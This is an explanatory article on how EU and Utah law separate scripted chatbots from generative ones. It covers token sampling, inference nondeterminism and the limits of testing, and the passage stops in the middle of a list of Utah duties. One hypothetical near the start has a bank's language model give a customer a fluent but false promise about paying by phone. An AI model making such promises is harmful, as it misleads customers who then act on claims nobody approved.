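# How regulation separates generative AI from scripted software, and whether unpredictable output is the right test

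## What separates a scripted system from a generative one?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language, in writing or by voice, and it can be scripted, generative or hybrid. A scripted system can produce only outputs that a person wrote or fixed before use. A generative system composes new text, images or sound from patterns learned from data, so a customer may receive a sentence that no one has read before. Many products are hybrid systems, which combine a generative or learned component with fixed answers, rules, templates or retrieved documents.

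Legislators, standards bodies and regulators in several countries impose duties on generative systems but not on scripted ones. Their wording varies considerably, and much of it is based on the idea that generative output is unpredictable. "Unpredictable" can refer to several distinct properties, which are easier to tell apart once it is clear how the two kinds of system work.

### One question, three systems

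Suppose a bank customer has this problem: "My new card hasn't come and I fly on Friday. What can I do?"

The simplest chatbot works from a decision tree, a fixed set of menus in which each choice leads to another menu or a stored reply. A customer whose bank card is late chooses Cards from a menu of Cards, Payments and Account, then "Not arrived", then "Ordered over ten days ago", and gets a paragraph with delivery times and a phone number. The customer can't type, and no branch deals with travel, so there is no way to mention a flight on Friday. Other scripted chatbots accept typed messages and search them for keywords. In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, classes both designs as rule-based and warns that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses specific words or syntax. A customer who writes "hasn't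 come" where the programmer expected "not arrived" may get no useful answer. With either design, though, a bank employee could have read in advance every sentence the customer might see.

A chatbot with a trained classifier lets customers type freely but still sends prewritten replies. Its developers list the purposes a message might have, called intents, and write one reply for each. They also collect example phrasings, which they use to train the classifier to score every intent for any new message. The program then sends the reply for the highest-scoring intent. *Intent Classification for Bank Chatbots through LLM Fine-Tuning* (Lajčinová, Valábek and Spišiak, 2024) describes such a chatbot for Slovak banking websites, with a few hundred intents. On about 300 real customer questions, the chosen classifier agreed with human annotators 77.2% of the time, compared with roughly 67% for the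 system it was to replace. Preparing the training data can be laborious. For the chatbot in *A Financial Service Chatbot based on Deep Bidirectional Transformers* (2020), a business team spent about a year gathering 22,630 questions and sorting them into 381 intents.

For the customer with the late card, the classifier probably sends the same paragraph as the decision tree, but it may send the wrong one because intents can overlap. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced a collection of 13,083 banking queries under 77 intents, some of which partly overlap. Questions that fit no intent cause more trouble. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tested a classifier on a public set of 150 intents. It was right on 96.0% of the questions that belonged to one of them, but recognised only 58.1% of the questions that belonged to none.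 When they trained it on 75 intents and tested it on 75 others, it scored zero, because it could produce only the labels from its training. So the classifier may often choose badly, but it can only choose from the stored replies.

A reply that the developer or operator fixed in advance is a predetermined output, whatever selects it at the moment of use. Lajčinová and colleagues also tried generative language models as the classifier, giving each model a customer's question and four options to pick from. One model, after further training, reached almost 80%. The customer would still have received a reply from the store of fixed replies.

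A language model that writes its own answer, rather than selecting a stored one, might reply, "Sorry your card is late. You can add it to your phone today and pay with that while you travel." This reply takes the flight into account, which neither of the other systems could do. It is the best of the three answers if the bank offers that service. Otherwise, the customer has received a fluent but false promise that no employee wrote or approved.

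### How a language model writes

The language model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take the process apart using a customer-support example. The model has a fixed vocabulary of *K* tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given all the text so far, it computes a raw score *z* for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

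$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting above zero. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new scores for the next position. It repeats these steps until the reply ends.

Hydari and Iqbal's example shrinks the vocabulary to four candidate actions, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials come to 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125. The first candidate therefore has a probability of 12.182 / 19.125, or 63.7%. Changing the temperature leaves the scores alone and reshapes the odds:

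| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A refusal that occurs about once in fifty draws at temperature 1 occurs about once in thirteen at temperature 2. Because the model adds each token to the text it uses to compute the next scores, one unusual draw early on can change the rest of the reply.

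A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero in the formula, so programs that accept the setting generally skip the draw and always take the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Above zero, the draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. The same seed, model, text and arithmetic therefore produce the same reply.

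A company that builds on someone else's model may not have these controls. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings for its newest Claude models, and some values return an error.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

A person who calls a chatbot unpredictable may mean any of three things: the same input gives different outputs on different runs (nondeterminism), nobody wrote the output in advance, or nobody can anticipate or test the full range of possible outputs. An ordinary chatbot built on a language model has all three properties, which is probably why legal texts don't distinguish between them, but some other software has only one.

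A script that rolls a virtual die and shows one of six greetings produces output that varies from run to run, but somebody wrote every greeting and a tester can read all six in a minute. Hydari and Iqbal include a similar example in an appendix, a sampler with four possible outcomes and no AI. Output can also be consistent and checkable without anyone having written it in advance. A pocket calculator always gives the same product for 48,317 and 9,206, and anyone who knows arithmetic can work out what it should be.

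The classifier with stored replies is harder to place. A person wrote each of its finite set of replies, and it normally chooses the same one for the same message. But customers can phrase their questions in more ways than anyone could list, so no test covers every pairing of question and reply. A bank can therefore vouch for every reply and still be unable to rule out that a customer reporting fraud will get the one about delivery times.

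| System | Varies between identical runs | Nobody wrote the output | Nobody can check the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu with stored replies | No | No | No |
| Dice-rolling script | Yes | No | No |
| Pocket calculator | No | Yes | No, a known rule covers every case |
| Classifier with stored replies | Normally no | No | Replies can all be read; pairings cannot all be tested |
| Language model, ordinary sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
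| Language model, temperature zero, exact repetition | No | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row is harder to achieve than it looks. On ordinary servers, setting a language model's temperature to zero is not enough to make it give the same output every time for the same prompt, though many people assume it is.

### One prompt, a thousand times

Horace He, writing for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested the assumption in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He gave a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. He got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

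The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result: (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs these models, and the results agreed to the last bit. This counts against the usual explanation, which is that a GPU's many cores finish in a random order and so add numbers in a random order.

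His own explanation is that the output varies with the server's workload. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same question can produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. This usually has no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied for first place, a tiny difference can swap them, and the rest of each reply then builds on different text. The server is, strictly speaking, deterministic, since the same complete set of requests would give the same results. But the output still varies for an individual user, who can't control everyone else's requests.

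He rewrote the three kinds of kernel that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS, the organisation behind a widely used serving program, adopted the method in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and reduced the average slowdown to 34.35%. It also let users attach a seed to each request, so that output repeats even at temperatures above zero.

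Other studies have found causes besides batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced differences under greedy decoding to the number and version of the GPUs as well as to batch size. It also found that in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, early rounding differences could grow until they affected accuracy, so the variation is sometimes more than a choice between two correct names for a birthplace. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, which removes any influence from other users, and studied how the arithmetic changes when servers save and reuse earlier computation. The size of the effect depends on how certain the model's prediction is. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical variation hardly matters for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matters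 a great deal for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

He's remedy leaves the model unchanged, with the same training and the same capacity for error. If the model had given a wrong birthplace, the new kernels would have produced that wrong birthplace in all 1,000 runs. A legal test based only on whether identical inputs give varying outputs would therefore put the same model in different categories depending on a server setting.

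### Counting what a tester would have to read

The range of a scripted system's output can be counted. If the bank's decision tree offers three choices at each of three steps, it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 paths, and so at most 27 stored replies, plus the 13 menus that lead to them. One person can check every path in a morning and correct any errors. The results then hold for every customer until somebody edits the script.

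A reply of 50 tokens is about two or three sentences long. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the figure Hydari and Iqbal use for their own illustration, has 50,000<sup>50</sup> possible replies of exactly that length, or about 9 × 10<sup>234</sup>. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10<sup>250</sup>. A machine that had checked a billion replies a second since the beginning of the universe would have checked fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>.

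This comparison is a little unfair, because nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that the model would practically never produce. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) offers a better measure, the "branching factor", which is the number of equally likely next tokens that would carry as much uncertainty as the model's actual probabilities. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, it was only 1.28 on science and mathematics exam questions. For another tuned model, writing stories, it was 2.17. Raising these figures to the 50th power gives about 230,000 plausible replies for the exam questions and about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> for the stories. These numbers are rough, and probably too low for the opening of a reply, since the branching factor tends to fall as the text gets longer.

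So the realistic number of replies to a narrow factual question is closer to what a large filing cabinet could hold than to the astronomical figure. But that count applies to one prompt, and customers can type anything. Yang and colleagues also found that unexpected material in the prompt raises the branching factor again, which suggests that the strangest conversations have the widest range of replies. Their measurements used a sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, and a system without that setting can still produce those tokens, though rarely.

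A tester can only sample a generative system's replies. If 3,000 replies to a representative mix of questions contain no bad one, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one reply in 1,000 is bad. But a bank with a million such conversations could still send out close to a thousand bad replies, and the tester learns little about how the system answers questions unlike those in the sample. The classifier needs both kinds of test, because somebody can read all its replies but can only estimate how reliably it matches questions to them.

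### What depends on the classification

A statute, standard or guideline has a scope test, meaning the words that decide which systems it covers. If a company's chatbot falls within that scope, the company may have to disclose that the customer is dealing with a machine, maintain safety procedures for users in distress, mark synthetic text or images as such, or validate the model before relying on it. Otherwise, the rest of the text doesn't apply to the chatbot. The bank in the example could send the same paragraph about card delivery from a stored file or from a language model, and have different obligations in each case. Those obligations may also depend on what the drafters meant by "unpredictable". A bank that fixed its seeds and installed batch-invariant kernels might escape a test based on variation between runs, but it would still fall under one based on whether a person wrote the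 reply.

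## When does a chatbot count as AI under European Union law?

The AI Act, the European Union (EU)'s general law on artificial intelligence, applies to "AI systems". Whether software counts as one depends on how it arrives at its outputs, not on whether those outputs vary. A company that offers such a system to the public as a chatbot must usually tell people that they are dealing with AI. If the chatbot composes text, the company must also mark that text so that other software can recognise it as AI-generated. Neither duty applies to a chatbot that only offers a menu of stored replies.

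### The definition

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system in one long sentence. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides that sentence into seven elements. The Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to publish such guidance.

| Words of Article 3(1) | How the Commission reads them |
|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Hardware and software of any kind, including quantum computers |
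| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human control, even if a person has to type the input |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Learning while in use, which is optional |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers coded, or that one can deduce from the system's behaviour or training data |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Machine learning, or reasoning from knowledge that people encoded |
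| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad kinds of output, "content" being new text, images, video, music and the like |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An effect on objects or on digital spaces |

Ordinary software satisfies much of this list. The bank's decision tree runs on a machine, serves a purpose and puts text on a customer's screen. Whether a chatbot counts as AI therefore depends mostly on the fifth element, which the Commission calls indispensable.

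Legislators explain that element in *Recital 12*, one of the numbered paragraphs at the front of the Act that guide its interpretation but create no duties. They describe the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI systems and say the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

The definition does not depend on whether a system's output varies. The dice-rolling script gives varying output but falls outside the definition because a programmer wrote the rule and the script only executes it. A spam filter, one of the Commission's examples of an AI system, normally gives the same verdict on the same email. A language model that gives the same output every time for the same prompt is also an AI system.

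Adaptiveness is the only element that concerns changing outputs. According to the European Commission, a system that keeps learning in use "may produce different results" than it did before for the same input. But legislators wrote only that a system "may" adapt, and the Commission concludes that adaptiveness is not required. If it were, the Act would not cover a language model that finished training before the bank launched the chatbot and that learns nothing from customers.

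The Commission comes closer to a test of authorship when it explains autonomy. It says a system has some independence if it can generate an output that no person manually controlled or "explicitly and exactly specified". A bank employee specified the exact text of a stored paragraph about delivery times, so a decision tree that returns it might fail this element too. But the Commission doesn't develop the idea. It treats autonomy as a result of inference, so this element depends on the fifth.

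EU legislators have cited unpredictability as a reason for regulating AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks inherent to AI systems, alongside bias, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. The list helps explain the requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives welfare benefits. The regulation did not change the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), so unpredictability is one of several risks that justify regulation but is not part of the test for whether software counts as AI.

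### What counts as inferring

Engineers usually say that a model infers when somebody runs it, for example when it receives an email and returns the label "spam". The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. It takes the words about inferring "how to generate outputs" to refer to the building phase, when the system acquires its method of turning inputs into outputs. The elements of the Act's definition do not all have to be present throughout the system's life. A classifier that learned last spring from 20,000 labelled questions, and has applied the same fixed numbers ever since, is still an AI system.

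Two kinds of technique qualify. One is machine learning, where the Commission's examples include spam filters that learn from labelled emails, robot arms that learn by trial and error, and language models that learn to predict the next token. Both of the bank's more advanced chatbots use machine learning. The intent classifier works much like a spam filter, but with several hundred labels instead of two. It is an AI system even though employees wrote every reply it can send.

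The other family does not have to learn from data. Human experts write down facts, rules and relationships, and a program called an inference engine combines them. The Commission's leading example is the early expert system for medical diagnosis. Suppose doctors encode two rules: a patient with a fever and a stiff neck may have meningitis, and a patient who may have meningitis needs hospital tests at once. Given the two symptoms, the engine applies the first rule, feeds the conclusion into the second and recommends the tests, although no doctor wrote a rule linking the symptoms directly to the tests.

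The Commission also counts older language software as AI if it works out the meaning of a sentence from grammar and logic. So a chatbot can be an AI system under EU law even if people wrote all of its rules and replies. This makes the Act broader than the common view of it as a law about machine learning.

### What the Commission leaves out

The European Commission describes four groups of software that fall outside the definition. It concedes that some of them can infer, but only "in a narrow manner".

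The easiest group to understand is basic data processing, meaning software that follows fixed human instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. The Commission's examples include a database that finds every customer who bought a product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet and a dashboard of sales figures. The bank's decision tree clearly belongs in this group.

Simple prediction programs are a second group, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, or one that estimates how long customer support will take from the mean of past cases. The Commission accepts that such programs may technically use machine learning, but excludes them because a basic statistical rule can match their performance.

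The Commission also excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods, and it names linear and logistic regression as examples. A weather simulation can be excluded on this ground even if it uses a learned model to approximate how clouds behave. The Commission treats a system's use "in consolidated manner for many years" as one sign that it does no more than basic data processing.

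The remaining group is classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program.

### The doctor and the chess player

The chess program uses minimax. It lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a set depth. It scores the resulting positions with a formula that a programmer wrote, for instance nine points for a queen and five for a rook. Suppose the possible replies to move A leave the program three points ahead or one behind, and the replies to move B leave it one point ahead or level. The program assumes the opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the program, so it scores A as −1 and B as 0, and plays B.

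According to the European Commission, this program can assess positions "without requiring prior learning from data". The medical expert system doesn't require any either. In both cases, people wrote all the rules, and the program combines them to reach a result that nobody wrote down for that case. Minimax is also a search method, and the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that do enable inference. The Commission adds that heuristic methods may lack adaptability, but this can hardly be decisive, because it has already made adaptiveness optional.

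The medical example is also shaky. The Commission presents expert systems for diagnosis as AI, but sixteen paragraphs later it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The word "certain" leaves room for some to be AI and others not, but the Commission doesn't explain how to tell them apart.

Later legislation gives some support to the wider reading. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union added an annex that sorts AI systems by technology for the bodies that assess high-risk products. One of its codes covers symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems, and systems based on search and optimisation. The annex classifies only systems that already count as AI, so this code suggests that some expert systems and search programs can qualify, but it doesn't prove that all of them do.

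Setting the Commission's examples beside the reasons it gives makes the difficulty plain:

| Example | Learns from data | People wrote every rule | Long-established method | Commission's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | Yes | AI system |
| Medical expert system | No | Yes | Yes | AI system, though "certain" ones are not |
| Minimax chess program | No | Yes | Yes | Not an AI system |
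| Logistic regression in optimisation | Yes | No | Yes | Not an AI system |
| Last week's average as a forecast | Technically | No | Yes | Not an AI system |

The expert system and the chess program match in every column except the last. No single column or obvious combination of columns accounts for the Commission's answers.

### Two readings of one paragraph

Critics objected as soon as the Commission published a first version in February 2025, and the July 2025 text keeps the passages they criticised. Under Recital 12, an AI system goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, argues that the word "or" means any one of the three should be enough, so the Commission can't accept that a method infers and still dismiss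 it as basic data processing. ICCL also considers it irrelevant how long people have used a technique, and calls the argument from performance an excuse.

ICCL argues that the exclusion covers logistic regression only when the method is used to speed up an optimisation. Logistic regression gives each factor, such as income or missed payments, a weight learned from past cases, and adds up the weighted factors to estimate a probability. On this reading, a public authority that used it to decide who qualifies for benefits would be running an AI system.

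Lawyers writing for Data Protection Report, a legal blog, read the same paragraph the opposite way. They thought regression methods could now fall outside the Act, and expected insurers and lenders to welcome this because many underwriting and credit-scoring systems would escape the high-risk duties. Two informed readers reached opposite conclusions, which is perhaps the best evidence that the drafting is unclear.

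More fundamentally, the lawyers object that the examples have no obvious underlying logic. They trace this to Recital 12, which excludes systems whose rules were defined only by humans but includes expert systems, whose rules humans define. It seems to them that the Commission is separating basic rules from complex ones, regardless of who wrote them, without drawing a clear line between the two.

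A bank whose chatbot uses a small intent classifier built with logistic regression might argue, based on the Commission's wording, that the chatbot contains no AI. The argument would probably fail, because matching a customer's message to one of several hundred intents isn't mathematical optimisation in the usual sense, and no average or similarly trivial rule would work as well. ICCL's reading would give the bank no basis for the argument.

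### What the Commission could answer

The contradiction began with the legislators, who told the Commission to exclude systems based on rules that people wrote and to include expert systems. The Commission had to follow both instructions, which can be reconciled by emphasizing the words "automatically execute operations". When a customer chooses Cards, the decision tree opens the Cards menu, exactly as a programmer specified. An expert system derives a conclusion from several rules, for a combination of facts that its designers may never have considered. This distinction leaves a plain menu outside the Act and brings in a symptom checker with an inference engine. But it also brings in the chess program, so the Commission could keep its principle only if it stopped using that program as an example of excluded software.

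The European Commission can also reply that it never offered a mechanical rule. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission asks readers to judge each system on its architecture and functions, and warns that no exhaustive list of systems is possible. The lawyers at Data Protection Report suggest that the test of age could be defended because the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand. This defence fits badly with the inclusion of what the Commission calls "early generation" expert systems, which are among the field's oldest products.

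Its strongest point is that classifying software as AI usually has few consequences. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because the heavier duties apply only when a system also involves a prohibited practice or a sensitive use. In those cases without requirements, misclassifying a borderline system has no effect. This is much less reassuring for chatbots, because the duty to disclose nearly always applies once a chatbot that talks to the public counts as an AI system.

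### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

That duty is in Article 50(1), and it falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and offers it under its own name. A bank that builds a chatbot for its own website is a provider. In *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which the European Commission published on 20 July 2026, the Commission sets out four elements, all of which must be present:

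- The software is an AI system under Article 3(1).
- The provider intends it to interact, with information or actions passing in both directions. A single question and answer is enough.
- The interaction is direct, so a tool that only helps call-centre staff to draft their answers falls outside.
- The other party is a natural person, as opposed to another machine.

The first element excludes the scripted chatbot. The European Commission says that the definition doesn't cover simple automated response mechanisms, such as out-of-office emails and "rule-based quick message answers". The bank's decision tree is clearly excluded. A keyword chatbot probably is too, though the definition guidelines leave a little doubt, because they list searching and matching among the operations by which knowledge-based systems reason, and a program that looks for "not arrived" in a message does both. But the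 exclusion deals specifically with automated replies, and it would be of little use if it didn't apply to keyword rules.

The trained classifier with stored replies meets the first element, but its provider might contest the second. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, contrasts a genuine two-way exchange with "merely collecting data or providing automated responses". A bank could argue that sending stored replies is merely providing automated responses. That argument is hard to maintain under the Commission's fuller guidelines, which look for a response that fits the context. Choosing the card-delivery paragraph for a customer whose card is missing seems to qualify. The better view is that the customer must receive a notice, even though all the replies were written in advance.

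National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and they will have to apply the same difficult definition. AKOS, the Slovenian agency that advises companies on Article 50, refers them to the Commission's guidelines on the definition for the first element, whether a system counts as AI.

Two exceptions apply. One covers systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime, unless the public uses them to report offences. The other covers interactions in which the presence of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission wants this second exception read as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant that only professional developers can use would qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website would not. The Commission also expects more care for elderly people and some other groups, who are among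 a bank's customers.

The person must receive the notice no later than the first interaction. "You are interacting with an AI system" would be enough. The word "assistant" is too vague, a sentence in the terms and conditions is too easy to miss, and most customers won't understand "this system uses LLMs". One prominent notice will usually be enough, but the Commission thinks reminders will probably be needed in riskier settings, including financial advice, complaints handling and AI companions. If a conversation mixes generated replies with ones that staff have properly reviewed and sent, only the generated ones need disclosure.

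### Marking what the system writes

Article 50(2) covers a smaller group of AI systems, those that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text. It applies only to new output, not to output that merely reproduces or rearranges existing content. A classifier that sends stored replies therefore needs the notice but no marking.

According to the European Commission, the provider of a generative system must put a machine-readable mark in the output and make available a means of detecting it. Watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logs and digital fingerprints can all be used. The solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as current technology allows. A bank may rely on marks that the developer of its language model has built in, but the bank remains responsible for showing that they meet the standard. Article 50(2) doesn't require a label that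 customers can see.

Several kinds of output need no mark, including single words, image captions, source code and messages that only machines read. Providers are also exempt where the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. A narrow exemption covers technical material that stays within a business, but consumer-facing systems can't use it. None of these exemptions seems to fit the language model's two sentences about adding a card to a phone, which are new text meant for a customer to read and act on.

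For the bank's possible chatbots, the position is roughly this:

| Chatbot | AI system? | Notice under Article 50(1)? | Marking under Article 50(2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu with stored replies | No | No | No |
| Keyword rules with stored replies | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Trained classifier with stored replies | Yes | Probably | No |
| Language model, ordinary sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
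| Language model, exact repetition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Dates and fines

The definition has applied since 2 February 2025 and Article 50 since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, extended the deadline for the marking duty to 2 December 2026 for providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August. That deadline has now passed. The Omnibus did not extend the deadline for the notice, so a chatbot that both talked to customers and generated text needed its notice in August even if its marking could wait until December. The Omnibus also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

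A breach of either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as the European Commission explains. For most companies the limit is the higher of the two, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises it is the lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined up to €150,000. In the Omnibus, the European Union extended the lower limit to "small mid-cap" companies, which have outgrown the small-business category but aren't yet large. When setting a fine, authorities must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was intentional.

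### Generation as a sign of breadth

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build chatbots and other products. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 3(63) defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but legislators gave no way to measure either. The European Commission proposed one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025.

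The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or generate images or video from text.

The compute threshold stands in for the size of the model and the amount of training data together, because the number of operations is roughly proportional to the product of the two. The European Commission chose a figure typical of a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A billion-parameter model would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

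$$6 \times 10^{9} \times 1.7 \times 10^{13} \approx 10^{23}$$

The Commission justifies the other half of the criterion by arguing that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators have fewer abilities, but they can still produce enough different things to serve many tasks.

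The Commission calls the criterion indicative and compute an imperfect proxy, and it lets the range of tasks a model can actually do override both parts. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is exceptionally versatile. A model that used 10<sup>24</sup> operations to learn to transcribe speech meets the criterion, since it generates text, but isn't general-purpose because transcription is all it does well. A chess model trained with as much compute doesn't meet the criterion, because it generates neither language nor images. Even a model that writes and sings original songs on request isn't general-purpose if it can only make music, however surprising the songs are.

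## What do "non-scripted" and "not fully predetermined" mean in American law?

Under both phrases, a chatbot's legal status depends on whether its replies were fixed in advance. Utah has used "non-scripted" in its statutes since 2024, and "not fully predetermined" comes from the GUARD Act, a bill before the United States Senate. The trained classifier with stored replies probably falls outside both, although the European Union treats it as an AI system. Neither the statutes nor the bill defines its phrase, so much of the meaning depends on the surrounding words.

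### Utah's three conditions

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act began as Senate Bill 149. In it, the Utah Legislature defined generative artificial intelligence as an artificial system that meets three conditions:

- It "is trained on data".
- It "interacts with a person using text, audio, or visual communication".
- It "generates non-scripted outputs similar to outputs created by a human", and does so "with limited or no human oversight".

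The bank's decision tree and keyword chatbot fail the first condition, because nobody trained them on data. An expert system for medical diagnosis also fails it, even though it can reach conclusions that no doctor wrote down. The trained classifier meets the first two conditions but probably fails the third, because employees wrote every reply it can send. A language model that composes its own replies meets all three. It still meets them if the bank makes its output exactly repeatable, because nobody scripted the replies.

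A system can also fall outside the definition if its human oversight is more than "limited". Oversight is hardly "limited" when a bank employee reads and corrects every draft before the customer sees it, but it probably is when a supervisor reads one conversation in a hundred the next day. Legislators set no threshold between the two.

Utah's legislators also barred companies from arguing, when the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces a consumer law, that generative AI "made the violative statement". According to Byte Back's *Utah Legislature Passes Private Sector AI Bill* (2024), this holds a company responsible for the actions of the tool it chooses to deploy. If the bank's language model falsely promises a customer that a late card will work on a phone, the bank can't defend itself by blaming the model.

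The following year, legislators narrowed the Act through two bills, SB 226 and SB 332 (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*). In SB 226, they rewrote the second condition to require that the system be "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". A program that turns a completed form into a product description communicates with a person in text but isn't designed for conversation. A tool that drafts answers for call-centre staff doesn't converse with a consumer. Both could meet the 2024 definition but would probably fail the new one. The "non-scripted" condition stayed the same and is now in *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025), a chapter of the state code that took effect on 7 May 2025.

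The main duty is light, since a business only has to tell consumers that they aren't talking to a human if they ask, according to Rosenkoetter (2025), in *Utah Enacts Law Requiring Generative Artificial Intelligence Disclosures*. In the European Union, the bank would have to volunteer this at the start. Utah is stricter with state-licensed occupations, whose members must disclose generative AI without being asked if the interaction is "high-risk". That category includes collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving personalised advice that people could reasonably rely on for significant personal decisions.

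### What "only" does in the mental health law

Utah's House Bill 452, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), uses "scripted" to describe what it exempts. The bill defines a "mental health chatbot" as one that uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. Its supplier must also claim, or a reasonable person must believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition.

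The exemption covers technology that "only" provides "scripted output, such as guided meditations or mindfulness exercises", or only analyses what a person enters to connect them with a human therapist.

The word "only" means that a single generative feature can disqualify a product from the exemption. An app that plays 200 recorded meditations is exempt. If its supplier adds a window where a language model discusses the user's anxiety, the app loses the exemption because it no longer provides only scripted output. But the law applies to an app without the exemption only if the app meets both conditions of the definition. If the new window just answers questions about the subscription, nobody would mistake it for a therapist, so the supplier has no new duties.

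A court would probably exempt an app that plays recorded meditations and also matches users with therapists. Read strictly, the word "only" excludes the app because it does both, but it would be odd if two exempt features added up to a regulated product.

The exemption for scripted output may have no legal effect. A product can't be a mental health chatbot without generative AI, which by definition produces non-scripted output, so the law wouldn't cover an app containing only recordings even without the exemption. Perhaps legislators wanted to reassure the makers of meditation apps. The exemption for matching users with therapists has more effect, because it can apply to a chatbot that composes its own questions.

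Legislators gave guided meditations as an example of scripted output but didn't exempt meditation as a subject, so an app whose language model composes a new meditation for each user isn't providing scripted output. A harder case is a meditation that a language model wrote once, a therapist checked, and the supplier now plays to everyone. Although no person composed the words, the recording seems scripted because the supplier fixed them before anybody heard them, which let a therapist check exactly what every user would hear.

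A supplier whose chatbot does fall within the law must:

- tell users that the chatbot is AI and not a human, before they first use it, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask;
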